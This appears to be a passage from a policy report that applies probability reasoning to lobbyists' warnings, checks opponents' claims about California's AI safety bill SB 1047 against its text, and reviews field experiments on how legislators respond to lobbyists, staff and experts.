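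Suppose 20 of every 100 bills are seriously harmful. A group that objects to most bills opposes 95 percent of the harmful ones and 80 percent of the harmless ones, or 19 harmful bills and 64 harmless ones. When this group objects, the chance that the bill is harmful is 19 in 83, or about 23 percent, which is barely higher than the 20 percent the legislator started with. A more selective group opposes 70 percent of the harmful bills and 10 percent of the harmless ones, or 14 harmful bills and 8 harmless ones. Its objection raises the probability to 14 in 22, or about 64 percent.

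| Group | Likelihood ratio of an objection | Chance of harm after an objection | Chance of harm if the group stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual objector | 1.19 | 23% | 6% |
| Selective objector | 7 | 64% | 8% |

The habitual objector's silence (last column) is far more informative than its objection, because it stays silent on only 17 bills in 100, and only one of those is harmful. Legislators should likewise take notice when a company supports a bill that would restrict it, or when a group that usually favors regulation opposes one, because these positions go against the company's self-interest and the group's habit.

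Two sensible legislators can hear the same credible warning and still disagree about the bill because they started with different estimates. A legislator who thought at first that only 5 percent of such bills were harmful would put the chance that this one is harmful at 27 percent after the selective group objected, and one who started at 50 percent would put it at 87.5 percent.

Nobody has exact records of which past bills were harmful, and this is hard to establish, especially for bills that failed. It is much easier to count how often a group objects, and that count limits the share of its objections that can be right. If a group opposes 83 bills in 100 and only 20 are harmful, then at most 20 of its 83 objections, or 24 percent, can be right, however expert the group is. California's committee analyses list the organizations for and against a bill, so staff could count objections from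 the groups they hear from most. They would need to include only comparable bills that affect the group, because a technology trade association has no reason to take a position on a bill about school lunches.

A legislator who knows nothing about a group's record shouldn't assume that it objects habitually. If the group is equally likely to be a habitual or a selective objector, its objection raises the probability of harm from 20 to about 31 percent.

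### Ten letters and one opinion

Kousser imagined officials hearing from many opponents at once. Suppose a legislator receives ten letters, each from a group with the habitual objector's record. Multiplying the odds by 1.19 for every letter raises the probability of harm from 20 percent to about 58 percent. That calculation is valid only if the letters are independent, meaning that once we know whether the bill is harmful, knowing that one group objected doesn't help us predict whether another will. If all ten rest on a single trade association's analysis, they count as one letter, and the probability rises only to 23 percent.

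Opposition letters are usually only partly independent, because companies may share a law firm, a trade association or an investor. Andreessen Horowitz invested in Fei-Fei Li's start-up, so a legislator could not safely count their opposition to SB 1047 as two separate opinions, even if Li's view was sincere. It would also take twelve independent letters from habitual objectors to outweigh one from the selective group.

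Federal agencies already seem to discount copied letters. Tran and colleagues left exact and near-duplicate campaign letters out of their collection, partly because earlier research had found that mass comments have little measurable influence on final rules. Letters that rest on the same analysis but use different words are harder to spot.

Opponents can end up repeating each other without coordinating. Suppose a bill is as likely to be harmful as harmless, and each company's lawyers read it correctly two times in three. The companies take positions one after another, and each can see the earlier positions but not the legal advice behind them. The first two companies' lawyers think the bill harmful, so both oppose it. The third company's lawyers think it harmless, but two readings outweigh one, so the company opposes it too. The fourth can work out that the third would have opposed the bill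 whatever its lawyers thought, so it relies on the same two readings and also opposes the bill, whatever its own lawyers think.

Economists call this an information cascade. People see what others did but not what those others knew, and sensibly follow them even when their own evidence points the other way. From then on, their choices add no new information. After ten companies have opposed the bill, the evidence still amounts to two legal readings, and the probability of harm is 80 percent. Someone who counted ten separate readings would put it at 99.9 percent. If the bill is harmless, there is a one in nine chance that the first two companies both misread it and the rest follow.

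A little new evidence can break a cascade. If the third company had published its lawyers' advice, the fourth would have had a reason to trust its own lawyers. A legislator can ask witnesses what they had concluded before they heard what others thought, and what they based it on.

When legislators take cues from colleagues, information from a single source can also spread through a legislature. *Persuasive lobbying and the value of connections* (Awad and Minaudier, 2025) models an interest group that can share information privately with one legislator, who then publicly endorses a position. The endorsement changes votes only if the legislator's views are close enough to the group's for the group to persuade them, and close enough to the middle of the chamber for others to believe them. The group's information is verifiable in this model, so members have good reason to follow the endorsement.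 If the group had offered only claims that members couldn't verify, they might trust those claims too much because they came from a colleague. A member who heard first from the group and then from the colleague might also count the same claim twice.

### Biased groups that know a lot

Developers have an interest in overstating what a bill would cost, but they also know more than anyone else about how long an audit takes or whether a test is feasible. A legislator who ignored all industry objections would do well when they came from the habitual objector, but would miss the selective objector's correct warnings about 14 of the 20 harmful bills. Always deferring to industry would also be a mistake, because rejecting every bill the habitual objector opposes would block 64 harmless bills to stop 19 harmful ones.

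Some of the research reviewed in *Delegation and Lobbying* (Groll and O'Halloran, 2025) finds that agencies become partly captured because they have to bring their own preferences closer to an industry's before it will give them detailed information. This follows from the logic of cheap talk. In the example of the bill scored from 0 to 100, officials who moved 5 points toward the developer could place the damage in one of three grades instead of one of two, but they would also cut the bill back further than they had first thought right.

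Groll and O'Halloran's model is a reason to be careful when interpreting an industry's silence. If lobbying is cheap for the industry and unpleasant for the agency, the agency may propose a rule so weak that the industry has no need to lobby. An unopposed bill may therefore be harmless, or its sponsor may already have removed whatever the industry would have fought. Legislators can look at earlier drafts to find out which.

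Support for a bill can also be self-interested. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that the largest technology companies are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them, and that such rules tend to protect established firms. A company with billions in revenue can afford an audit that a small rival can't, so supporting compulsory audits may be less of a sacrifice than it appears. Dickinson cites this influence, along with legislators' lack of technical knowledge, to argue for relying on general law instead of new statutes for each technology. The suspicion is weaker for a bill like SB 1047, which would have exempted most small rivals. Firms that sell audits or safety tests would gain more directly from such bills, just as the bail industry stood to gain from the Idaho law it helped write.

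Safety advocates are also interested parties. They may have less money at stake than developers, but many depend on donors who worry about catastrophic risk, and some have staked their careers on it. If an advocacy group would endorse 95 percent of useful safety bills and 80 percent of useless ones, its endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 1.19, the same as the habitual objector's warning, even if everyone in the group is sincere.

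## Checking the warnings about California's SB 1047 against its text

Opponents of SB 1047 made many specific warnings in 2024, and anyone can still compare them with the wording of the bill. How hard that would have been for a legislator at the time depends on what each warning was about:

- Some were about what the bill said, such as the warning that founders could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. A lawyer with the text can check these.
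- Some were about technology, such as the warning that a developer can't switch off a model once the public has downloaded it. For these a legislator needs an engineer, preferably one with nothing to gain from the answer.
- Some were predictions about companies, such as the warning that they would leave California. Nobody could check these in 2024, although legislators could ask how similar predictions had turned out.

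A single warning often combined three claims. "The kill switch will destroy open-source AI" assumes that the bill required developers to be able to shut down models they had already released, that this is impossible, and that developers would respond by releasing nothing. If the bill had no such requirement, the other two claims don't matter, so it makes sense to read the bill first.

Anyone checking a warning also had to use the right version of the bill. FastDemocracy, a bill-tracking site, lists Assembly amendments to SB 1047 on 20 June, 3 July, 19 August and 22 August, so an objection that was right in May could be wrong by July. The text was easy enough to find, since the California State Assembly's June committee analysis printed the whole bill, with the proposed amendments, at the end.

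The final version kept the June version's thresholds and most of its duties, including outside audits. It required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, to be able to shut down copies of a model under their control, and to publish a redacted version of their safety protocol, though they could decide most of the protocol's details. The bill also protected whistleblowers, required cloud companies to check who was buying large amounts of computing power, and planned a public computing cluster, CalCompute, for academics and start-ups.

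Two days before the veto, the research institute Brookings published *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), which compares four of the opponents' claims with the bill's text. It favors the bill on most points, so the opponents' own letters are worth reading alongside it.

### The supposed guarantee of safety

Andreessen Horowitz published *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, an interview with its partner Anjney Midha, on 19 June 2024. Midha (2024) said that developers would have to prove that their models "can't possibly be used" for any of the hazardous capabilities the bill defined, and called this an impossible standard.

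The bill did not contain the requirement Midha described, which would have been impossible to meet. The closest version was a spring draft, which *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces. It let developers skip most of the duties if they could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had a hazardous capability. A marked-up copy at LegiPlex shows that legislators replaced those words with a requirement for "reasonable assurance". In *Lies and deception*, the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that by the time of Midha's interview, the bill also stated that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". The certificate was also optional, because a developer who couldn't give the assurance could still train the model by following the bill's precautions.

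Wiener described the heart of the bill as a set of safety measures, according to *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024). In July he wrote to Andreessen Horowitz to dispute its public statements, and the firm's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, replied on 2 August. By then the firm had changed its argument. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) quoted the bill's sentence saying that full certainty isn't required, and complained that the bill gave no other guidance on how much assurance would be enough. That is a reasonable complaint for a lawyer to make, but it contradicts Midha's claim that the bill requires developers to prove misuse is impossible, since such proof would require certainty.

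In August the legislature replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a standard that courts have applied for hundreds of years and that already covered AI developers under negligence law. Brookings thought the misreading had probably helped bring about the change, which it expected to make the legal position clearer and the safety work somewhat less rigorous. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) repeated the misreading after the amendment, when it asked Newsom on 6 September for a veto, partly on the grounds that the bill demanded "unrealistic guarantees".

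### Jail for failing to foresee misuse

Y Combinator, which funds and advises start-ups, organized a letter from founders against the bill. They claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*.

The claim had some basis in the text, which at that stage required a developer to send the state a certificate, signed under penalty of perjury, describing the critical harms its model might cause and the risk that its safety protocol would fail to prevent them. But perjury in California requires willfully stating as true something one knows to be false, so a founder who honestly failed to think of a misuse would not have committed it. Wiener made the same point in his July letter, which Brookings quotes.

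Ramaswamy conceded in his reply that Wiener was "generally correct" about this. His remaining objection was that company officers would be swearing to estimates. They would have to decide which risks to mention and how serious to make them sound, and might fear prosecution if they left out something terrible but unlikely. Their lawyers would then tell them to list every conceivable danger, which would make the certificates less useful to the state. This prediction about how nervous executives behave is far more plausible than the founders' claim about the law. Brookings also mentions a worry that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the clause, though prosecutors seldom charge perjury because intent is hard to prove.

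The August amendments removed the perjury clause and relied instead on California's ordinary civil liability for lying in documents submitted to the government. Brookings doubted that this would matter much in practice. Some press coverage still got the old clause wrong. Government Technology's *Congressional Democrats Urge Veto of California AI Bill*, a reprinted San Francisco Chronicle story, said developers could no longer face perjury charges if they certified a model as reasonably safe and it then ran amok. Even under the old clause, they could have faced those charges only if they had lied.

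### The shutdown duty and open-source AI

Opponents' warnings about the shutdown duty matched the bill's text more closely. On 6 August, Fei-Fei Li, whom Newsom later appointed as an adviser, argued in *Fortune* that the bill would put a "kill switch" in every model above its threshold. Li (2024), in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm…*, predicted that programmers would hesitate to build on software that someone else might delete, and that this would "devastate the open-source community". Open-source AI here means models that developers publish for anyone to download and modify.

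Since 20 June the bill had required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of "a covered model" and of any of its derivatives "controlled by a developer". Wiener told Andreessen Horowitz that the duty applied only to models within the developer's control. Ramaswamy replied that this limit was written only for derivatives, and that nothing limited the duty for the original model.

Brookings largely accepted Ramaswamy's reading. "A covered model", without a qualifier, would seem to include one the developer had already released. But the bill also counted unmodified copies as derivatives, and derivatives outside the developer's control were exempt, so the two provisions conflicted over a copy on someone else's computer. Earlier drafts had clearly limited the duty to models under the developer's control, so the June amendment, which was meant to reassure open-source developers,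 made the wording less clear.

The technical part of the objection to the shutdown requirement was sound. Mark Lemley, a law professor, explained in Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming* that open-source developers can't track what other people do to their code or make sure that an off switch still works. A critic in GZERO Media's *California wants to prevent an AI "catastrophe"* similarly complained that the bill seemed to assume developers could control models derived from theirs. In August the legislature added "controlled by a developer" to the clause on covered models as well, so the shutdown duty no longer applied to models that the developer had stopped controlling.

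Ramaswamy's other argument about shutdown was weaker. The duty to build in a kill switch began before training, and he wrote that developers couldn't know in advance whether a model would be covered, so they would have to build one into every model. But a company knows whether it is about to spend more than $100 million on computing.

Li and Representative Zoe Lofgren also worried that nobody would build a product on a model that its developer could turn off. But many start-ups already built products on closed models, which the developer runs on its own computers and can withdraw at any time, even though depending on a supplier in this way is a real business risk.

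The bill's duty of care could also have discouraged open-source releases. Brookings notes that people can strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. If a developer released a model with dangerous capabilities anyway, a jury might decide that the developer had been careless. Supporters would call that the purpose of the bill, and it isn't possible to tell from the text whether it would have been good policy.

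Opponents were also right about models that other people had altered. Under the 16 May version, someone could change another company's model as much as they liked without taking over legal responsibility for it. Midha compared this to making a car manufacturer pay for accidents in cars that drivers had modified. The final bill moved responsibility to anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. For cheaper modifications, responsibility stayed with the original developer, who only had to take reasonable care. Wiener cited the $10 million threshold as an answer to the open-source community's concerns (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), but it addressed only part of the complaint.

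### Start-ups and the $100 million threshold

The most widespread claim was probably that the bill covered start-ups. Li wrote that "budding coders and entrepreneurs" could not predict every use of their models, and Andreessen Horowitz presented itself as defending "little tech". Wiener answered that the bill applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train.

One of Ramaswamy's objections to that answer was that even young AI companies "routinely" had training costs above $100 million. His evidence was that several had raised more than that from investors, but the amount a company raises doesn't show how much it spent on training one model. The July text, quoted by the law firm Orrick (2024), counted only the cost of a model's computing, at average cloud prices. It therefore excluded researchers' salaries and the cost of data, which Midha had asked about.

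The firm's letter also listed Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and, probably, OpenAI's GPT-4 as already above a lower threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. A reader needs no technical knowledge to catch the mistake. The sentence that Ramaswamy quoted from the bill applied the lower threshold to models made by fine-tuning a covered model, but companies had trained these three from scratch, for which the threshold was 10^26. No covered model existed yet for anyone to fine-tune.

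The letter also compared the bill to American export controls from the 1990s, which restricted computers slower than today's phones. Those controls measured a machine's speed, while SB 1047 counted the total operations used to train a model. At the letter's figure of 15.8 trillion operations a second, an iPhone 14 would need about 200,000 years to reach 10^26. The worry that a fixed number will go out of date is fair, and the legislature had already dealt with falling prices by adding the $100 million condition. Once 10^26 operations cost less than that, a model trained with that many would no longer be covered.

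But Wiener's answer was not quite right either. In July, the lower threshold for fine-tuned models, 3 × 10^25 operations, had no dollar figure attached. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, 3 × 10^25 would cost about $30 million, and the price would fall every year. So the bill could have reached some companies that spent much less than $100 million, as Ramaswamy said. Brookings disagrees, and attributes Ramaswamy's claim that the bill covered fine-tuning "regardless of training costs" to a misreading of how the bill defined a developer. Ramaswamy also wrote that "anyone" who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law, but then the threshold for fine-tuned models would have had no purpose. The August amendments exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning.

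The letter also complained that, starting in 2027, a new state agency could change the thresholds with no rules to guide it. The final bill gave this power to a Board of Frontier Models. Brookings mentions it as a protection for small companies, because the board could raise the thresholds if they began to cause problems. The text allowed the board to use the power in either way, so legislators had to decide how far they trusted the board.

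Li's warning about universities also went beyond what the bill's text supports. She predicted a "death knell" for academic AI, then acknowledged that academic models fell below the threshold and would be covered only if public investment grew a great deal. Her stronger argument was that academics depend on models that large companies publish, and might lose them. Lofgren made the same argument about small firms. By this argument, the bill would hurt start-ups even though it didn't cover them. The argument depends on whether Meta and others would really have stopped publishing models.

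### Lofgren's case for waiting

Lofgren, a Democrat from San Jose and her party's senior member on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August, and the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published the letter. She repeated the claims about kill switches and open-source models, but her main argument didn't depend on them. She wrote that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy". Developers had no standardized test that could establish with confidence whether a model could cause a critical harm, and she thought it premature to base legal duties on such tests.

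Lofgren added that the bill would make companies follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, that "does not yet exist". Other House members repeated this in a letter to Newsom. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, replied in *Setting the Record Straight* that the bill didn't make the guidance compulsory and that NIST had released some in July. But the July document was only a draft, so Lofgren was right that the final guidance didn't exist.

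Without denying that the science was immature, Gandhi argued that society can't wait for perfect information about a risk before reducing it, and that the bill only asked for reasonable care. He also pointed out that leading developers had already promised the White House they would test their models for dangerous capabilities. A company that has promised a test is in an awkward position if it then calls the test too undeveloped to require. Still, a company has good reason to want clearer tests before it faces a penalty of 10 percent of the cost of its model, which it wouldn't face for breaking a voluntary promise.

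If tests can't reliably show that a model is dangerous, they can't reliably show that it is safe either. Delaying the law therefore carried its own risks, because developers would have kept releasing models on the basis of the same immature tests, without a legal duty to take care. Lovely observed that the industry was cautious about regulation while racing to build more powerful systems.

Lofgren accepted those risks because she saw little evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties, and ample evidence of present harms such as discrimination and misinformation. She also cited a federal report from July that advised the government to monitor open models instead of restricting them. On 19 August, Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, another Silicon Valley Democrat, proposed federal control of the physical tools needed to make weapons as an alternative to the bill's approach (Lofgren and Eshoo,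 2024). They added that a California law couldn't stop someone in another state from publishing a dangerous model online, where Californians could download it.

That second letter, sent to the Speaker of the Assembly in response to the August amendments, helps show whether Lofgren was merely repeating the industry's position. The two members praised the new public reporting requirements and supported the whistleblower protections and CalCompute. They remained opposed because they still saw no sound evidence for the core of the bill, an objection that no rewording could have met. They had also consulted the committee's own scientists, engineers and lawyers, and attached a staff memo on the amendments. It seems more likely that Lofgren was persuaded than that she deferred to industry, even though those staff talk regularly to industry.

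A state legislator would have had trouble settling the matter by looking for a more senior expert. On the day of Lofgren's first letter, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton are among the most cited AI researchers. They thought the risks might arrive within years, while Lofgren thought the evidence for them was thin. Reading the bill more carefully would not have resolved this disagreement about the risks.

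### From Li to Pelosi to OpenAI

By late August opponents were citing one another. Lovely described a chain in which Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House of Representatives, relied on Li and Lofgren, and OpenAI then relied on Pelosi and Lofgren. The original documents confirm each of these links:

- On 6 August *Fortune* published Li's article. Lofgren's letter, dated the next day, doesn't cite it.
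- On 16 August Pelosi (2024), in *Pelosi Statement in Opposition to California Senate Bill 1047*, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". Her statement linked to Lofgren's letter, to the House members' letter and to Li's article, and recommended Li as a guide to "a better path".
- On 21 August OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener opposing the bill. The company quoted Lofgren twice and cited the opposition of Pelosi and other members of Congress.
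- On 22 August the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wrote to Newsom, with footnotes to Lofgren's letter and a statement by Representative Ro Khanna.

The endorsements also shared wording. In Li's article, "significant unintended consequences" and "stifle innovation" are in separate paragraphs. The California Chamber of Commerce joined them a day later in its summary, *‘Godmother of AI’ Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation*, which said Li had warned of significant unintended consequences that would stifle innovation. Pelosi credited Li with a warning in nearly the same words, adding harm to the American AI ecosystem. OpenAI then repeated the warning and attributed it to Pelosi and California's congressional delegation, without mentioning Li. The similar wording doesn't prove that Pelosi's office worked from the Chamber's summary, since two people could condense the article in the same way.

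Someone who read only OpenAI's letter would therefore have thought that several senior politicians had each reached this conclusion. Some of them had probably thought about it independently, and Lofgren certainly had. But Pelosi's statement added her reputation and very little new evidence, so it should hardly have changed the mind of a legislator who had already read Li and Lofgren.

OpenAI also quoted Lofgren's warning of a "real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release models in California. As one of those companies, OpenAI could have told Wiener whether it was considering either step, which would have been much better evidence than a politician's guess. Lofgren had supported the warning with a news report that Meta was withholding a model from Europe. Ramaswamy had cited the same article five days earlier.

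OpenAI's own argument, which doesn't depend on Pelosi, was that weapons risks are a matter of national security and belong with federal agencies that have the expertise.

Lovely also accused Andreessen Horowitz of starting false claims that other people then "laundered". The evidence for this is weaker. The firm had invested in Li's start-up, which neither she nor *Fortune* disclosed, and her claims resembled the firm's. But she didn't cite the firm and may have reached her view on her own. She also had a reasonable case about the wording of the shutdown clause.

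### What a lawyer could have settled in an afternoon

In the first week of August 2024, a member of the Assembly could have checked the warnings with a lawyer, using the July text and the letters received by then. The claim about guaranteeing safety would have taken a few minutes to check, because one sentence of the bill contradicted it. The claim about jail would have taken a little longer, since the lawyer would have had to look up the definition of perjury. The definitions at the start of the bill would have shown that it left out nearly all start-ups, and that Wiener's $100 million figure didn't apply to fine-tuned models.

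The lawyer couldn't have said which side was right about the shutdown clause, but could have said that the clause was unclear and drafted the few words needed to fix it. That is more useful to a legislator than a judgment about who was right. The legislature added almost exactly those words later in the month.

Other legal questions would have taken much longer to settle because only a court could decide them, though a good lawyer could have explained the arguments in an afternoon. Supporters said that companies couldn't escape the bill by moving, because it would apply to anyone doing business in California. Ramaswamy replied that the text never mentioned doing business in the state, that courts presume a state's laws apply only within its borders, and that developers could therefore avoid the bill by leaving. He also argued that it burdened trade between states so heavily that it violated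 the Constitution.

The lawyer would have been no help with Lofgren's doubts about testing, or with whether Meta would stop publishing its models.

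## Experiments on whether legislators follow lobbyists and experts

Lobbyists' influence is hard to measure because they choose whom to visit. A member who meets a lobbyist and then votes as asked may have already planned to vote that way. *Lobbying and Democracy* (2025), which covers four policy areas in Congress, finds that conservative groups tend to lobby members from conservative districts, and estimates that lobbying has only a modest effect on votes. Field experiments avoid this problem by choosing at random which legislators a lobbyist or adviser contacts. If those legislators later behave differently from the rest, by more than chance would explain, the contact caused the difference.

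Most of these experiments have concerned subjects such as veterans' benefits and college funding. One concerned AI policy, though not a frontier safety bill.

### Three lobbyists in two legislatures

For *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) worked with three lobbyists in two unnamed state legislatures. The legislature in the Southeast had few staff and low pay, while the one in the Northeast was among the best-resourced in the country. The lobbyists were pressing for measures they actually wanted, and all already had good relationships with legislators. In each of four sessions, the researchers randomly chose which legislators would get a factual briefing from the lobbyist, then counted how many publicly supported the measure.

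| Session | Lobbyist | How the briefing arrived | Sign of support | Without briefing | With briefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016, Southeast | Citizen advocate for veterans | Meetings in legislators' offices | Cosponsoring a bill | 16.3% | 13.5% |
| May 2016, Northeast | A private college's lobbyist | Two emails | Tweet | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| January 2017, Northeast | The same lobbyist | Email and post | Tweet | 3.4% | 2.4% |
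| March 2018, Northeast | President of a colleges' trade association | Email | Tweet | 0% | 0% |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and the percentages for tweets represent very few people. In May 2016, for example, the researchers counted six supportive tweets in the group without a briefing and three in the group with one. Still, the first three experiments rule out a large benefit from lobbying. After adjustment for differences between bills, the estimated effects are −1.2, −1.4 and −0.9 percentage points, and the margins of error allow for a gain of at most about 3 points. The fourth experiment is less informative because nobody in either group tweeted.

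The college's lobbyist asked every legislator to tweet but sent the research only to a selected group. Those two experiments therefore test whether the facts added to the effect of the request, and apparently the facts did not.

A few offices answered the emails, including a legislator who replied "I am on board", so the lack of a detectable effect can't be because nobody read them. In the Southeast, the advocate met 22 of the 24 assigned legislators in person and still had no detectable effect.

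### The same briefing from a staffer

In another group in the Southeastern experiment, a staffer for the legislature's own bipartisan Veterans Caucus was assigned 29 other legislators and gave them the same information as the advocate. Legislators cosponsored 26.7 percent of the bills that the staffer was assigned to brief them on, compared with 16.3 percent in the control group.

More than half of that gap was luck, because the staffer happened to get more than a fair share of two popular bills. After correction, the gain was 4.0 points, with a standard error of 3.1, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 10. The corrected gap between staffer and advocate is about 5 points, with a margin of error of roughly 7, so this experiment alone can't establish that legislators trust staff more than lobbyists.

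Better evidence that staff can persuade comes from the previous year, when the same staffer briefed members of the same legislature. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer 2018) reports that these briefings raised cosponsorship by 60 percent. Zelizer's dissertation, *Legislating while Learning* (2018), gives the underlying figures. The experiment covered 76 legislators and 16 veterans' bills, with four bills randomly selected for each legislator's briefing. Legislators cosponsored 13.5 percent of the bills they heard about and 8.1 percent of the others. The gain of about 5 percentage points has a standard error of about 2, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the effect is small in absolute terms. Zelizer explained in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* that talking to 20 legislators won one extra cosponsor.

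The staffer told legislators that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills and left out the views of other politicians and interest groups, so the briefing was a fairly clean test of the effect of information. It mostly affected legislators who already tended to support the sponsor's bills and did little to convince the rest.

These results fit what legislators report about themselves. All the legislators interviewed for *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators* wanted more independent research agencies. Jacobson and colleagues also saw lawmakers defer to nonpartisan experts in early state lawmaking on AI.

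### A warning about a flawed bill

One of Zelizer's 16 bills had a drafting error serious enough that powerful lobbyists opposed it. The staffer's briefing therefore criticized the bill, and it is the closest thing in this research to a warning. Among legislators who didn't get the briefing, 78 percent cosponsored the bill and 93 percent voted for it. Among those who did, cosponsorship was 16 percentage points lower and support in the floor vote was 17 points lower.

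The percentages imply that 21 legislators were due to get the critical briefing and 55 were not. Five of the 21 withheld their votes, compared with 4 of the 55, so the warning probably reduced the bill's support by three or four votes. Zelizer chose this bill after seeing what had happened to it, and acknowledges that this makes the result less reliable.

Zelizer finds it reassuring that legislators backed away from a badly drafted bill. But the sponsor corrected the error after the briefings and asked for cosponsors during the floor debate on the corrected version. Some legislators who had heard about the flaw still held back from cosponsoring. They may not have noticed the correction, or may have decided that a bill with one serious error probably had others. If the same thing happens with AI bills, an amendment that fully answers an objection won't win back everyone the objection put off.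 That may help explain why opposition to SB 1047 in the Senate grew despite the August amendments.

### Meals and phone calls

The clearest sign that lobbyists can influence legislators comes from an experiment in California. *Social Lobbying* (Grose, Lopez and colleagues, 2022) describes how a lobbying firm working with the researchers randomly divided the whole legislature into three groups. The firm asked one group to meet in their Capitol offices, asked another to meet in a local restaurant, and requested no meeting with the third. At both kinds of meeting, the lobbyist asked the legislator or an aide for a social media post supporting a state policy.

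Only the restaurant meetings increased legislators' support for the policy. According to the researchers' summary in Good Authority, *When lobbyists and legislators socialize*, support was over 25 points higher among legislators reached in social settings than in either of the other groups. Camp and colleagues give the effect as 12 points. The smaller figure may be based on everyone the lobbyist invited to a restaurant, including those who never came.

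The request was the same in both places, so the restaurant's added effect must have come from something other than facts. The researchers suggest that people in a relaxed setting have more time to listen and are in a better mood. Legislators may also find it awkward to refuse a small favor over dinner. The effect was weakest among those whose politics were furthest from the interest group's, so a meal seems better at getting potential allies to act than at converting opponents. One of the researchers, Pamela Lopez, is a partner at a lobbying firm, which has an interest in evidence that lobbying works. Random assignment limits how much that could have distorted the comparison.

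Meals of this kind are common. In a survey of lobbyists in ten states, 90 percent of the 316 who answered said they had lobbied lawmakers in a coffee shop, restaurant or other social setting. Only about 5 percent of the invited lobbyists took the survey.

Phone calls from lobbyists seem to have less effect. Camp and colleagues describe an experiment by Alan Yan in 2020 in which a call from an interest group's staff did not make state legislators more likely to support its bill. There was some evidence that calls from constituents did. Bergan (2015), in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*, reports an earlier experiment in which legislators who received at least one call from a constituent were 11 to 12 percent more likely to support the bill.

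Learning what voters think can also change how legislators vote. In 2008, Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals and gave a random half of the legislature the results for their own districts (*Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?*). Those legislators were much more likely to vote in line with local opinion. But Kalla (2018) concluded from a later field experiment that most state legislators don't care about learning public opinion (*Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites*). They may use a relevant poll if it arrives just before a vote, but make little effort to find one.

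A company can be both an interest group and a constituent. The founders who signed Y Combinator's letter against SB 1047 were part of an organized campaign, but a founder who phoned a local Assembly member would also have been a voter and perhaps an employer in the district. The experiments suggest that the call would have influenced the member more than the letter.

### Emails about AI policy

The experiment on AI measured a much earlier step, whether legislators would look at information at all. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with a nonpartisan think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices in late 2021, nearly every one in the country. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others gave expert information with a fact sheet. The rest only introduced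 the think tank and linked to its website. Each kind had two versions, one about economic and international competition and the other about ethics.

The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked through to the material, or registered for or attended a December 2021 webinar. Compared with the introductory email, expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and stories raised it by 34 percent. The researchers treat these two results as equal. The competition and ethics versions also did equally well.

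The increases are relative. If 10 percent of offices had engaged with the introductory email, a 34 percent increase would bring the figure to only 13.4 percent. A click shows only that somebody in the office, often an aide, was curious. That person might have rejected everything in the fact sheet, and the researchers did not measure votes or opinions about any bill.

Schiff and Schiff also found that legislators engaged more in well-resourced legislatures and in states that had not yet passed a law on AI. Legislators may have been most curious where the subject was new. They have since heard a great deal about AI from people who want their votes, so the 2021 figures may no longer apply.

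Stories don't always help. In email trials on substance use, reported in Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention*, legislators clicked on the fact sheet more often when senders wrote about their own experience, but opened the email, replied and clicked less often when senders wrote about someone else's. The story of Robert Williams was also about someone else, so a story's effect must depend on other factors too, perhaps the subject or the sender.

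The main lesson for Kousser's conjecture is that a vivid account of what a bill might do to a start-up can probably get as much attention as a technical analysis of the bill, and safety advocates can tell vivid stories too.

### Are legislators wary of lobbyists or wary of acting?

Lobbyists' briefings in Camp and colleagues' experiments did not raise support among legislators, even in a legislature with few staff of its own, where members had the most to gain from outside help. This is evidence against the idea that legislators who lack expertise will accept whatever an interested party says, and it fits the theory of cheap talk.

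But who provides the information still seems to matter. Legislators who judged only the reasons would respond the same way to identical briefings from an advocate and a staffer. If they really do respond differently, they are relying partly on the source and deferring to staff to some degree. This is sensible, since the staffer had less to gain, but the industry's case could then be more persuasive when it comes from somebody who doesn't look like a lobbyist. Much of the opposition to SB 1047 came from such people, including Li's article and the statements by Lofgren and Pelosi. These experiments don't show how a legislator would have responded to a Stanford professor or a former Speaker of the House.

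Legislators also take cues from colleagues. Zelizer's dissertation finds that positions spread among close peers, and that cues determine far more of them than earlier research had suggested. Box-Steffensmeier, Christenson and Craig (2019) studied endorsements in the letters that members of Congress send one another about bills. Early on, support from a well-connected interest group was a strong cue for members with limited information. As a bill progressed, the number of organizations supporting it mattered more. This gives some support to Kousser's point about "so many industry voices", though the study wasn't an experiment, and groups may prefer to endorse bills that would do well anyway.

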